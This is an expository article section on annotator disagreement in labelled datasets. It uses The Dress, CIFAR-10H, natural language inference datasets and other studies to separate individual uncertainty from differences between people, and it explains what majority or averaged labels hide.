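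One person's answers to different items are also linked. Someone who tends to call blurry animals "dog" will do so on many images. In CIFAR-10H, for example, each person labelled 200 images. For each separate image this does no harm, since its labels come from different people. But anyone who estimates a figure for the whole dataset, such as an overall error rate, has less information than the number of labels suggests. Survey statisticians use a rough formula for this:

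effective number of labels = total labels / (1 + (m − 1) r)

Here m is the number of answers per person and r is the correlation between any two answers by the same person. With m = 200 and a correlation of 0.05 (an invented value), the dataset's 511,400 labels would carry about as much information as 46,700 independent ones. The correlation can be much larger. In Wallisch and Karlovich's pictures of crocs, a viewer's answer to one picture strongly predicted their answers to the others.

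Recruiting from one group causes a subtler problem. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) argue that annotators' social and cultural backgrounds lead them to disagree systematically, and that majority votes and averages obscure this. If so, the average label from people of one background can differ from the average for the whole group. Suppose the half of group B who see blue all live in one town, and a project recruits 50 annotators there. All 50 say "blue". These labels are i.i.d. draws from the town, but they all share the same error as evidence about group B. They put the share who see blue at 100% when it is 50%, and the usual formula for sampling error would give that estimate a margin of zero.

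The surveys of The Dress show how large such errors can be. White/gold answers made up 59% of Wallisch's first run and 21% of Chen and Sakurai's 268 responses. If the population rate were 59%, a random sample of 268 people would typically be off by about 3 points, but this one is off by 38. Even allowing for differences in method, the two sets of answers can't be treated as draws from one distribution. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues recruited their laboratory participants by word of mouth and social media on two campuses, MIT and Wellesley College, which is a poor way to get a random sample.

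People can also pick up their answers from each other. The same researchers found that participants who already knew the picture used fewer distinct colour terms than newcomers did. In one analysis, those participants also had about 1.5 times the odds of giving one of the two famous answers instead of something else, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for country, so it is weak evidence on its own. The researchers still concluded that experience had shaped the language people used, and a public argument over "white and gold" or "blue and black" is the kind of experience that would do this.

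### Splitting the total into two parts

How much of the spread in an item's labels comes from people who waver, and how much from differences between people? For two categories, count "blue" as 1 and "white" as 0. The label of a randomly chosen person then has variance p̄(1 − p̄), and this splits exactly:

p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The first term on the right is the average variance within a person, and the second is the variance between people. The equation holds because the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) equals p̄ minus the mean of pᵢ², and the variance of the pᵢ equals the mean of pᵢ² minus p̄². When we add them, the mean of pᵢ² cancels, which leaves p̄ − p̄².

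Entropy splits in a similar way and works for any number of categories:

entropy of the average = mean individual entropy + mutual information

The mutual information between label and annotator is the number of bits by which learning who answered reduces our uncertainty about the answer, on average. By definition it is the mean over people of

Σ pᵢ(k) log₂ [pᵢ(k) / p̄(k)]

where the sum runs over the categories k. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so this breaks into two pieces. The piece with log₂ pᵢ(k) is minus person i's entropy, and its mean is minus the mean individual entropy. In the other piece, averaging pᵢ(k) over people gives p̄(k), so it becomes −Σ p̄(k) log₂ p̄(k), the entropy of the average. Mutual information is therefore the second quantity minus the first, as the equation requires.

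| Group | Variance within people | Variance between people | Total variance | Mean individual entropy | Mutual information | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| C | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |

An averaged label gives the totals, which are the same in every row. In group C, differences between people make up 64% of the variance but only 53% of the entropy, because entropy counts a 10% chance of the other answer more heavily. So whether "most" of the disagreement on an item lies between people may depend on the measure.

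The split matters to anyone who wants to know how much a result would change if they collected the labels again. Suppose 50 people label the photograph and a second round follows. The typical change here means the standard deviation of the share who say "blue", in percentage points.

| Group | Variation if the same 50 people answer again | Variation if 50 new people answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.1 | 7.1 |
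| B | 0 | 7.1 |
| C | 4.2 | 7.1 |

When the panel is fixed, repeated labels differ only because of variance within people. A company that always uses the same annotators could find its labels for group B perfectly repeatable and wrongly conclude that another company would get the same ones.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used a model to try to separate the effects on real labels of difficult items, annotators' stable habits, each annotator's own reading of a particular item, and passing influences such as tiredness. They applied it to VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the annotators judged everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose were whose.

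Chew and colleagues found that the largest source of variation in error rates depended on what counted as an error. When they counted every departure from the consensus label, error rates varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale, against 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between rounds of labelling). When they counted only labels that the same annotator later rejected, error rates varied most between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 between items). They conclude that disagreement in this dataset comes mainly from stable differences between people.

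That may be right, but the second result is weaker support than it looks. It shows that some annotators reject their own earlier work more often than others do, and a strict judge would do that even without reading the sentences unusually. A further analysis found that certain annotators consistently accepted or rejected certain others' labels, which supports the conclusion more directly. This effect (0.48) was smaller than the differences in strictness between judges (1.08) and in difficulty between items (0.97). Four people are also very few for estimating how much people vary. Chew and colleagues warn that with few annotators and few repeats, a model can attribute variation to the wrong source.

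### One label per person is never enough

Could a bigger crowd tell groups A, B and C apart? Suppose n people, each drawn at random, label the photograph once. The probability of any particular list of answers, with b "blue" and w "white", is

p̄ᵇ × (1 − p̄)ʷ

The individual probabilities pᵢ affect the probability of a list of answers only through their mean. All three groups have p̄ = 0.5, so every possible list of n answers has the same probability, 1/2ⁿ, in each group. Anything a researcher computes from the list (a share, an entropy, a significance test, the weights of a trained network) therefore has the same distribution in each group. By Bayes' theorem, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one of them, so someone who starts out thinking the three groups equally likely should still think so after any number of labels.

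The proof assumes a population much larger than the sample. If group B had exactly 1,000 members and all of them answered, exactly 500 would say "blue", whereas 1,000 torn people would split 500 to 500 only about 2.5% of the time. No labelling project could use this difference to tell the groups apart without polling everybody and knowing beforehand that the two camps were equal in size, which no project does.

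*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) proves the general result. Suppose we toss each of a large number of coins t times, and each coin has its own unknown bias p. The tosses carry information only about the first t moments of the distribution of biases, meaning the averages of p, p², and so on up to pᵗ. With one toss per coin, or one label per person, we can learn only the mean.

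### What a second answer reveals

Collecting even two labels of the photograph from each person is far better than collecting one, as long as enough time passes in between for them to forget their first answer.

| Group | "Blue" twice | One of each | "White" twice | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| C | 41% | 18% | 41% | 82% |

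Person i gives the same answer twice with probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)² = 1 − 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Averaged over people, same-person agreement is therefore 1 minus twice the variance within people. Two different people agree with probability 1 − 2p̄(1 − p̄), which is 0.5 in every group. The gap between these two rates is twice the variance between people, so the gap is 0 in group A, 0.5 in group B and 0.32 in group C. A project that collected two answers from each annotator could fill in the variance half of the earlier table without asking them how certain they felt.

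Tian and colleagues open with the case of group A. If each coin is tossed twice and the four possible results (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails) each turn up for about a quarter of the coins, nearly all the coins must be close to fair. They add that a coin that landed heads twice looks biased on its own, but the results from the other coins show that it is probably fair too. Similarly, a quarter of group A would say "blue" twice, and it would be a mistake to record those people as certain.

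Two answers per person settle the variance split but still not the entropy split. Suppose that in a group D, 32% of people always say "blue", 32% always say "white", and 36% are equally likely to say either. Its table row would be 41%, 18% and 41%, the same as group C's, even though everyone in group C leans one way with some doubt. The two groups also have the same mean and the same variance between people, but the mean individual entropy is 0.47 bits in C and 0.36 bits in D. Three answers per person can't separate the groups either, because both are symmetrical. With four, the proportion of people who give the same answer every time is 66% in group C and 69% in group D, a difference that would take a lot of people to detect.

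In general, estimates of the distribution improve slowly with more data. The obvious method treats each person's share of "blue" answers as their true probability of answering "blue". *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024) gives the error of that method as roughly 1/√t + 1/√N for N people with t answers each, so recruiting more people shrinks only the second term. If N is large enough, Tian and colleagues reduce the first term to about 1/t by working from the moments, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate.

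All this assumes that one person's answers are independent draws from a fixed individual distribution. The assumption fails if people remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which would make group A look like group B. It also fails, with the opposite effect, if annotators learn something or shift their standards between sessions.

In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), one annotator, whose labels served as the reference for everyone else's, rated 232 camera frames in May 2025 and again in August, and changed 54% of the exact labels. Most of the changes were small. Of the 161 frames that received a visibility class both times, 94% stayed within one class of the first rating, and 89% stayed on the same side of a good/poor division. Different people also confused neighbouring classes. On frames that the reference annotator had called "cloudy", 59% of the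 crowd's votes were for "obscured" and only 21% for "cloudy". The reference annotator might well have disagreed with those "cloudy" labels too if asked again in the summer, so the votes don't necessarily show a crowd disagreeing with an expert. With ratings three months apart, we can't tell whether the annotator was unsure all along or had moved the boundary between the classes.

### The calculation for The Dress

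Nobody has published the full two-answer table for The Dress, but Lafer-Sousa and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison. If we take the shares from their survey and count "something else" as a single answer, the chance that two randomly chosen participants agree is

0.57² + 0.30² + 0.11² + 0.02² ≈ 0.43

The stronger i.i.d. claim is false for this photograph. In their retest, 25 of 28 people (89%) gave the same description both times. If each person's descriptions followed the crowd's distribution, we would expect about 12 of the 28 to give the same description twice, and the chance of 25 or more doing so would be less than one in a million.

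The two figures come from different kinds of participants, though. Most people in the survey took part online, while the 28 came from the campus sample, which might have been more uniform. If so, two different people from that sample would agree more often. But even in Chen and Sakurai's very lopsided sample, with 79% on one side, two random people would agree only 67% of the time. The small retest is compatible with a true same-person agreement rate of about 72% to 98%, and even the low end of that range is slightly above 67%.

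The variance formula extends to several categories if we replace variance with the chance that two answers differ. Two different people give different answers 57% of the time, and one person asked twice does so about 11% of the time. So a bit less than a fifth of the disagreement comes from variation within each person, and the rest from differences between people. The retest was small, so the within-person share could be anywhere from 4% to about half. Participants may also have remembered their answers from a few days earlier, which would make this share look smaller than it is.

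As with the visibility ratings, people's exact answers varied more between sessions than their coarse ones. The same 28 people matched the colours of the stripes with a colour picker in both sessions, and their two sets of matches correlated at about 0.4 for the pale stripes and 0.6 for the dark ones.

### When nearly undecided people all agree

Unanimous labels can also mislead. Collins and colleagues give an example in which every annotator is 51% sure of the same category and clicks it. The shares of the labels then have an entropy of 0, while each person's belief has an entropy of 0.9997 bits, almost the maximum for two categories. Averaging the beliefs would give 51% and 49%, which is why the researchers prefer to ask annotators for probabilities.

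Asking these annotators again doesn't reveal their doubt, because they will choose the same category the second time. Repeats measure the spread of a person's labels, which can be much narrower than the spread of their beliefs. If half the population were 51% sure that the garment is blue, the other half were 51% sure that it is white, and everyone chose the color they thought more likely, the labels would match group B's, including on every repeat.

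## How sure are individual annotators when the group is split?

A hard label can hide an annotator's doubt, so researchers who want to measure that doubt have to ask for more than a hard label. Suppose an annotator thinks a blurry photograph is 70% likely to show a cat and 30% likely a dog. She might answer the usual requests like this.

| Request | Likely answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
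| A single label | "Cat" | All of her doubt |
| A label and a confidence rating from 1 to 6 | "Cat", 4 | Which other label she had in mind, and what probability she means by 4 |
| A probability for each label | Cat 70%, dog 30% | Whether she is right 70% of the time when she says 70% |
| A label, with "unsure" as an option | "Unsure" or "cat" | Which way she leans, or that she hesitated |
| A label now and another in a few months | "Cat" both times | Any doubt too small to change her choice |
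| A label and a written reason | "Cat", because the ears look pointed | How strong she finds the reason |

People are overconfident when they are right less often than their stated confidence implies. Checking for this requires a correct answer, which exists for a photograph of a cat but perhaps not for a sarcastic message. Overconfidence is less of a problem here than differences in how people use the same scale, because an overconfident annotator does feel sure. Collins and colleagues warn that "50%" may not mean the same thing to two annotators, and the same goes for a 4 out of 6.

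An "unsure" option avoids numbers, but people can choose it for several reasons. The annotators of VariErr, the sentence-pair dataset that Chew and colleagues analysed, could answer "I don't know" if none of the labels seemed suitable. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the annotators did so 331 times, or about a sixth of the time. Some may have been torn between two labels, while others may have thought that no label fitted.

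### Confident people on both sides

The most direct evidence comes from VariNLI-VE, a dataset that Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) describe in *In the Eye of the Beholder*. It uses a task called natural language inference, in which annotators take one sentence as given and judge whether a second is definitely true ("entailment"), definitely false ("contradiction") or not settled by the first ("neutral"). For example, they might be told that a little girl is running on the beach and asked to judge whether she is two years old.

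The dataset has 225 such pairs. The first sentence in each pair was originally a photo caption, so the researchers could also show annotators the photograph instead. Five people judged each pair in both forms, always the text first, for a total of 2,250 judgements. With each label, they wrote a one-sentence reason and rated from 1 to 6 how confident they felt that the label was correct. The 21 annotators were mostly master's students in computer science, and three of them co-wrote the study.

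| How the five votes fell | Text items | Mean confidence, text | Image items | Mean confidence, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 105 | 5.39 | 92 | 5.41 |
| 4–1 | 68 | 4.94 | 68 | 5.00 |
| 3–2 | 39 | 4.67 | 46 | 4.76 |
| 3–1–1 | 9 | 4.82 | 11 | 4.69 |
| 2–2–1 | 4 | 4.75 | 8 | 4.62 |

Annotators' confidence falls as their disagreement rises. On the text items, mean confidence was 0.72 points lower when the annotators split 3–2 than when they all agreed. That is more than the typical variation among items with the same voting pattern, which was 0.5 to 0.6 points. So a divided vote is some evidence of doubt, and people who read the entropy of averaged labels as a sign of uncertainty are partly right.

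But the mean confidence rating is still high at 4.67, almost three-quarters of the way up the scale. If votes split because everyone was torn, as in group A, we would expect ratings much nearer the bottom. Riedler and colleagues conclude that disagreement can reflect competing interpretations that people hold confidently.

The researchers' conclusion is reasonable, but the mean ratings don't quite prove it because they average over people. A mean of about 4.67 could come from five annotators who all chose 4 or 5, or from three at 6 and two between 2 and 3, in which case only the majority is confident. The researchers also didn't tie the ratings to probabilities, so a 5 might mean 80% to one annotator and 99% to another. They note that they did not analyse how individuals used the scale.

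The annotators' written reasons help explain how confident people can disagree. In one item, a dog is playing with a football, and the annotators judge whether the dog is happy. Three chose "neutral" because it is hard to tell whether a dog is happy, and two chose "entailment" because a dog at play most likely is. All five kept their labels when they saw the photograph. They may well agree that the dog is probably happy and differ only over whether "probably" is enough to count as "definitely true". An annotator can be very confident in the label "neutral" because she thinks nobody could know the answer.

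Such standards seem to be partly habit. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) compares the four VariErr annotators, who all judged the same pairs. One used "neutral" more often than the others and "entailment" less often, while another used "contradiction" the most.

Photographs did not reduce disagreement, although they should have if people disagreed only because the captions left things out. The mean entropy of the five votes was 0.47 bits for text and 0.54 for images, a difference that could be due to chance. With photographs, disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85. Confidence hardly changed either. Weighting the means in the table by the number of items gives an overall mean of 5.1 for both text and images.

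In one case, the annotators disagreed only after they saw the photograph. Given just the words "A man, a gun, and a dog", all five said they couldn't tell whether a hunter was posing with his dog. With the photograph, two still couldn't tell, two said the man was clearly shooting and not posing, and one accepted the description because they thought he was hunting. Riedler and colleagues suggest that people simplify a busy picture by focusing on one part of it.

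An annotator's thinking can change even when the label doesn't. The researchers compared the reasons each annotator gave for their text and image labels on the 170 items where the pattern of disagreement changed. In 157 of the 850 comparisons, the annotator kept the label but gave a different reason.

Riedler and colleagues also tested 13 models that can read both text and images. The models' uncertainty was only weakly related to the annotators' disagreement and confidence, with a median rank correlation of 0.24 for text and 0.15 for images.

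### Asking for probabilities

Collins and colleagues asked annotators for probabilities instead of ratings. Their dataset, CIFAR-10S, covers 1,000 of the small pictures in CIFAR-10H, each of which already had about 51 labels. They took the 886 pictures with the highest entropy and added 114 clearer ones for variety. They recruited 248 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and each person labelled 25 different pictures.

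For each picture, participants chose the most probable label and gave it a probability from 0 to 100. They could also choose a second label and give it a probability, and they ticked every label that the picture definitely did not show. Asking for only two probabilities saved time and lost little information, because about 77% of CIFAR-10H pictures have clicks on only two labels.

The researchers then had to fill in the rest of each distribution. Suppose someone gives "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, and rules out six of the other eight labels. The simpler method spreads the remaining 10% evenly over all eight, giving each 1.25%. The method Collins and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10S spreads it over only the two labels the person did not rule out, giving each 5%.

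This filling-in can add doubt that nobody expressed. If someone gave 100% to one label but did not rule out all the others, the researchers treated the remaining labels as possible and moved about a tenth of the probability to them. They chose that fraction by testing which value trained the best networks. A person who says "cat, 100%" and forgets to rule out "dog" and "deer" therefore gets a label with more than half a bit of entropy. The instructions also asked participants to consider how 100 other workers might respond. Someone who feels sure of "cat" but expects 30 of the 100 to say "dog" could reasonably enter 70%, which would reflect how much she expects others to disagree rather than her own doubt.

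With those reservations, CIFAR-10S supports the view that when people split over a blurry picture, they are also individually unsure. The entropy of its labels had a correlation of 0.596 with the entropy of the CIFAR-10H clicks. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because averaging the probabilities of about six people again mixes doubt with disagreement. Better evidence is that the new participants generally gave their top label a lower probability, and left more labels open, on the pictures that had divided the CIFAR-10H annotators.

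CIFAR-10S also contains cases where annotators mostly agree on a label despite being unsure. Nearly everyone who chose a single label for one picture chose "automobile", but people who could give probabilities also put some on "truck".

Two of the 27 pictures each participant saw were repeats. Only about 7% of people changed their top label the second time, and the rest changed the probability they gave it by 6% on average. Since the repeats came within one short session, some people probably remembered their answers. People could also be quite unsure and still rarely switch, because someone who gives the same label a 70% probability both times hasn't changed their top label.

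Participants took a median of 32 seconds per picture to give probabilities, compared with about 1.8 seconds for a click in CIFAR-10H. At those rates, six people giving probabilities take 192 seconds in total, about twice as long as 51 people clicking.

To see whether probabilities were worth the time, Collins and colleagues trained image classifiers on them. They used 900 of the pictures and 6,100 others with their ordinary labels. Each time one of the 900 came up in training, they used one randomly chosen person's answer as its label. The table gives the networks' loss (lower is better) on other CIFAR-10H pictures.

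| People whose answers the network could draw on | Clicks | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.17 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 1.49 |
| All (51 for clicks, 6 for probabilities) | 1.29 | 1.28 |

Probabilities from six people worked as well as clicks from 51, and probabilities had the largest advantage when there was only one annotator. Collins and colleagues recommend the method for fields such as medicine, where recruiting many experts is hard.

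In another experiment, they replaced the 900 labels with uniform ones that favoured no category. Networks trained on these labels had a loss of 1.60, nearly the same as with one annotator's probabilities. Most of the benefit of a single annotator's probabilities may therefore come from not training the network to be certain about hard pictures, whatever the annotator's doubts were. With six annotators, the loss was clearly lower than with uniform labels, so the six annotators' answers did carry information about the pictures.

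The exact percentages seem to matter less than the choice of labels. When the researchers split the probability equally between each person's top two labels, the loss was 1.30, compared with 1.28 using the percentages, a difference well within the margin of error. A project could get most of the benefit by letting annotators pick two labels.

### One person's 50% and another's

Annotators are not always less certain about the items they disagree on. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had three people score 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective) and say whether they were "not at all", "partially" or "entirely" certain of each score. The researchers expected less certainty about the texts that divided people, but the correlation between confidence and disagreement was only −0.09 and was not statistically significant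 (p = 0.125). A correlation of that size would have been significant over 1,000 texts, so the calculation probably covered only about 300 of them.

The annotators' scoring habits may have hidden a stronger relationship between disagreement and uncertainty. One of the three gave 625 texts a score of exactly 0 or 100, which creates large gaps with more moderate scorers even on texts that nobody finds difficult. The three-point certainty scale also leaves little room to express doubt, and adding up the three annotators' answers assumes that they all mean the same thing by "partially certain".

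The researchers later hired a fourth annotator, who was the least confident of the four and was "not at all certain" about 392 of the texts. Her scores still agreed best with everyone else's, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.68 with those of the other three, compared with only 0.53 to 0.63 among those three. Giving her labels less weight because of her doubts would have lost useful information.

In *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images*, Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen (2026) asked 104 volunteers to outline underwater objects and rate their confidence in each outline from 0 to 100%. The researchers could compare confidence with accuracy because they had clear photographs of the same scenes. Some volunteers gave high ratings to everything in a clear picture, while others used the whole range within one picture even though their outlines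 were accurate.

In clear and moderately murky water, people who were more confident drew slightly better outlines (a rank correlation of 0.26). In the murkiest water, there was no relationship (−0.01). Volunteers who saw a murky picture first reported about 55% confidence in their outlines, compared with about 30% in the other groups, but they did worse than those who had started with a clear picture. Perhaps seeing a clear picture first helps people realize how much they can't see in a murky one.

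Discarding the outlines with low confidence ratings did not improve the results. Agreement between annotators was a much better guide to whether an object was really there. So confidence ratings are poor evidence about who is right, but better evidence about how sure a person feels, especially when compared with that person's ratings of other items.

### Disagreeing with oneself

Asking annotators the same question twice avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently, since each person uses the scale in much the same way both times. Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* to check the judgements in SQUID-E, a dataset of frames from online videos. A single frame might show a table of food without showing whether the event is a wedding or a birthday party. Annotators rated from 0 to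 100% how confident they were that a frame came from a video of a particular kind of event. The instructions explained what 0, 50 and 100% should mean, which should make different people's ratings easier to compare.

Five months later, five of the annotators rated 60 frames again. Each person's old and new ratings correlated only slightly more strongly than different people's ratings did (0.788 on average, compared with 0.673).

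These figures can be used to roughly separate within-person from between-person variation. Suppose each rating is the sum of a part that everyone shares, a part that reflects one person's stable view of that frame, and a part that changes from one occasion to the next. The correlation between different people's ratings then estimates the shared part of the variance, and the correlation between the same person's ratings on different occasions estimates the shared and stable parts together.

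| Part of the variance | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by everyone | 0.673 | 67% |
| Stable differences between people | 0.788 − 0.673 | 12% |
| Changes from one occasion to the next | 1 − 0.788 | 21% |

About two-thirds of the variation that people don't share (0.212 out of 0.327) would appear even if the same person answered twice. Most of the disagreement about a video frame therefore seems to come from inconsistency in each person's own answers. For The Dress, the share was less than a fifth. The two cases look very different, although the comparison is loose because it sets ratings beside colour names and because five of the busiest annotators are not a random sample.

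Sanders and colleagues suggest three reasons for the stable differences. People look at different parts of a picture, know different things about the customs it shows, and have different ways of turning a feeling of doubt into a number.

The Estonian researchers also had two of the annotators score 250 of the texts again four months after the first round. On 220 of these texts, one of the original scores had been more than 50 points from the average of the other two. The two annotators' new scores correlated at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own old scores, but at 0.68 with each other. In the first round, correlations between pairs of annotators on the same texts had ranged from −0.24 to 0.15.

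Part of this improvement was inevitable because the researchers selected texts with unusually large gaps, and a second attempt would tend to close any gap that came from a careless or eccentric score. Even this part of the improvement shows that many of the largest disagreements did not reflect settled views. One annotator said that after several subjective texts in a row she might have begun looking for signs of objectivity, so the order of the texts may have affected some scores.

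### One cluster of judgements or two?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, examined the distribution of people's ratings for signs of opposing groups. For each of about 500 sentence pairs from five datasets, 50 people used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. The slider ran from "definitely not true" to "definitely true", and the middle meant that the second sentence could be true but did not follow from the first.

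A slider can show whether each annotator is torn or the group is divided into two camps that are each certain, which a single click can't. Torn annotators can all stop near the middle, while the two camps go to opposite ends.

The researchers first rescaled each person's ratings so that every batch of 20 had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes some of the differences in how people use the slider. After they had excluded unreliable participants, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. For each pair they compared two descriptions of the ratings:

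one cluster: f(x) = N(x; μ, σ²)

several clusters: f(x) = Σ wⱼ N(x; μⱼ, σⱼ²)

Here f(x) is the probability density of a rating x, and N is a bell curve with a given mean and variance. Each weight wⱼ is the share of ratings in cluster j, so the weights add up to 1. If people share one view and differ only through random error, a single bell curve should be enough to describe the ratings.

A description with more clusters can always fit the ratings it is based on at least as well, so the researchers held back ten ratings for each pair and checked which description predicted them better. For most pairs, extra clusters made no difference. Where they did, they usually improved the predictions, so the second cluster was not an accident of the sample. In 20% of pairs, the second cluster had a weight of more than 0.2. Few pairs had three sizeable clusters.

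In one example, people split into two clear clusters over whether swatting something means hitting it with force. Averaging their answers would give a moderate view that few of them held.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski show that many disagreements about language are reproducible, but they asked each person about each pair only once, so some clusters could come from people who would switch between two meanings if asked again. Ratings also bunch up at the end of the slider, where two bell curves may fit one lopsided cluster better than a single curve does. The 20% is therefore a rough estimate of how often people split into distinct groups. The other 80% includes many pairs on which everyone agrees, so not all of it reflects doubt.

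The researchers also tested whether people disagree because they have too little context. They showed some participants two words, others two sentences containing those words, and others a whole paragraph. The average variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, people shown only the words broadly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. Among those who read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some thought picnicking was ruled out and others thought it was still possible. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain some of the increase. But the extra information also gave people more to interpret, as it did with the photograph of the hunter.

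### A probable answer or two possible questions

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) studied the sentences themselves to work out why people disagree. Most of their items came from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels per sentence pair. They sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories and concluded that the same kind of label distribution can mean at least two things.

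A split among annotators can reflect one uncertain inference that they all make. In one item, the first text is "It's absurd but I can't help it. Sir James nodded again." and the second is "Sir James thinks it's absurd." Out of 100 annotators, 63 chose "entailment", 35 "neutral" and 2 "contradiction". A nod usually means agreement but not always, so each annotator may have thought that Sir James probably found it absurd. If so, the 63% can represent an individual annotator's degree of belief.

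A split can also reflect different interpretations of the question. Another item says that people who jointly request a product cannot restrict the timing of its release after it is issued, and asks whether it follows that they cannot restrict the timing. It does if the question is about the time after the product is issued, and 90 annotators chose "entailment". If the question is about the time before, the text doesn't give the answer, and 8 chose "neutral". This split could arise without any annotator being 90% sure. Those who had the later time in mind could be certain of their answer, although Jiang and de Marneffe point out that those who had the earlier time in mind would still have to guess.

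The distinction is useful, but applying it to an item involves guessing what annotators thought. For example, "entailment" received 63% of the votes for the Sir James item. If every annotator had been 63% sure and chosen the likelier answer, it would have received all 100 votes. Annotators must therefore have differed in how they read the nod or in how probable "entailment" had to be before they chose it, or have answered partly at random. Jiang and de Marneffe recognise that their distinction needs testing, and suggest using sliders, multiple labels and written explanations.

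In the main round of sorting, uncertain inferences like the one about Sir James were the largest category, at 29% of items. Disagreements about the meaning of a word came second, at 17%.

### When people accept each other's labels

Written explanations can show that two annotators who chose different labels do not really disagree. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators reviewed their differences and explained what had caused them. They often accepted the other person's answer as equally correct. Annotators had given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After the researchers counted these compatible answers as agreement and corrected mistakes, the figure was at least 72% for every question. In most of the remaining cases, annotators preferred their own interpretation but recognised the other as valid.

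An averaged label would show all of this as a divided vote, but each annotator had picked one of several labels they would have accepted, so they were neither unsure nor in disagreement.

Explanations also let researchers separate disagreements from mistakes. When the VariErr annotators reviewed their own work, they stood by 88.6% of their 1,933 label-reason pairs. After Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the rest, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Mistakes had therefore inflated the disagreement, but much of it remained, and the items still had 1.5 different labels on average.

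Annotators who stand by a label may not have been sure of it when they chose it. They reviewed their own reasons alongside everyone else's, which could have persuaded them either way. They also only had to say whether a reason made sense for its label, not whether the label was the best one.

Annotators who choose different labels usually reason differently. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorts annotators' explanations by the kind of reasoning they use, and finds that two people who reason the same way about a sentence pair are highly likely to give it the same label. This suggests that disagreement comes mostly from how people approach the sentences, and less from how they weigh the same considerations.

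### Which items resemble The Dress?

When annotators disagree about degraded pictures, it is mostly because each of them is unsure. The small images in CIFAR-10, the frames in SQUID-E and the objects in murky water all have a correct answer, but the picture doesn't show it clearly. People report less confidence as the water gets murkier, spread their probabilities more widely across labels for images that divide a crowd, and often rate the same frame differently a few months later. An averaged label is a fair, though imperfect, guide here to how unsure a typical person is.

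The items most like The Dress are those that people can interpret in more than one way, where each interpretation gives a clear answer. Examples include the sentences about swatting and about the release of a product, and perhaps the happy dog, where people apply different standards of proof. In natural language inference, annotators tend to be confident about the items that divide them, and they often still disagree when given more context. However, people who read a sentence one way can often accept the other reading once somebody points it out, while few viewers of The Dress can make themselves see the other colours.

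Ratings of subjectivity are harder to interpret. The Estonian annotators often changed their scores, which suggests doubt, but their stated confidence was almost unrelated to how much they disagreed.

The type of task isn't enough to classify every item, because a single item can produce both kinds of disagreement. In VariNLI-VE, annotators were shown a photograph of two large black dogs and asked whether "the pitbulls" were snarling at each other. Two accepted the dogs as pitbulls, two said they weren't, and one wrote that she couldn't confidently say.

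## What goes wrong when systems are trained and scored on averaged labels?

A network trained on averaged labels can't learn whether the annotators were each unsure or disagreed with each other, and a developer who tests it against labels that are also averaged won't notice that this information is missing. Majority vote loses the most information.

### What a majority vote removes

Suppose 30% of people take a certain kind of joke as an insult and the other 70% don't. If a project asks five random people about each joke, those who feel insulted win the vote on about 16% of the jokes. With 11 people per joke they win about 8%, and with a very large crowd almost none. Projects usually recruit more annotators to fix unreliable labels, which works when the minority is mistaken. But if the minority just reads the jokes differently, adding annotators removes their reading from the dataset.

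Reducing annotators' labels to a single label by vote hides their disagreement. A vote among Lafer-Sousa's participants would record The Dress as blue and black, and a vote among Wallisch's would record it as white and gold, but neither record would show that any participants disagreed.

In some real datasets, annotators disagree on nearly every item. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied Instagram comments that five annotators had each rated as not cyberbullying or as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying. They kept the 9,553 comments that at least three annotators called cyberbullying and on which one severity level got more votes than any other.

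| How the five votes fell | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 4.1% |
| 4–1 | 21.6% |
| 3–2 | 28.6% |
| 3–1–1 | 25.3% |
| No label with more than two votes | 20.4% |

In the last row, only two of the five annotators chose the label that was used for all five. The researchers also had to leave 1,757 comments out of their main tests because no single severity level received the most votes. Anyone who scores a system against majority labels faces the same problem, so the most divided items tend to drop out of the test.

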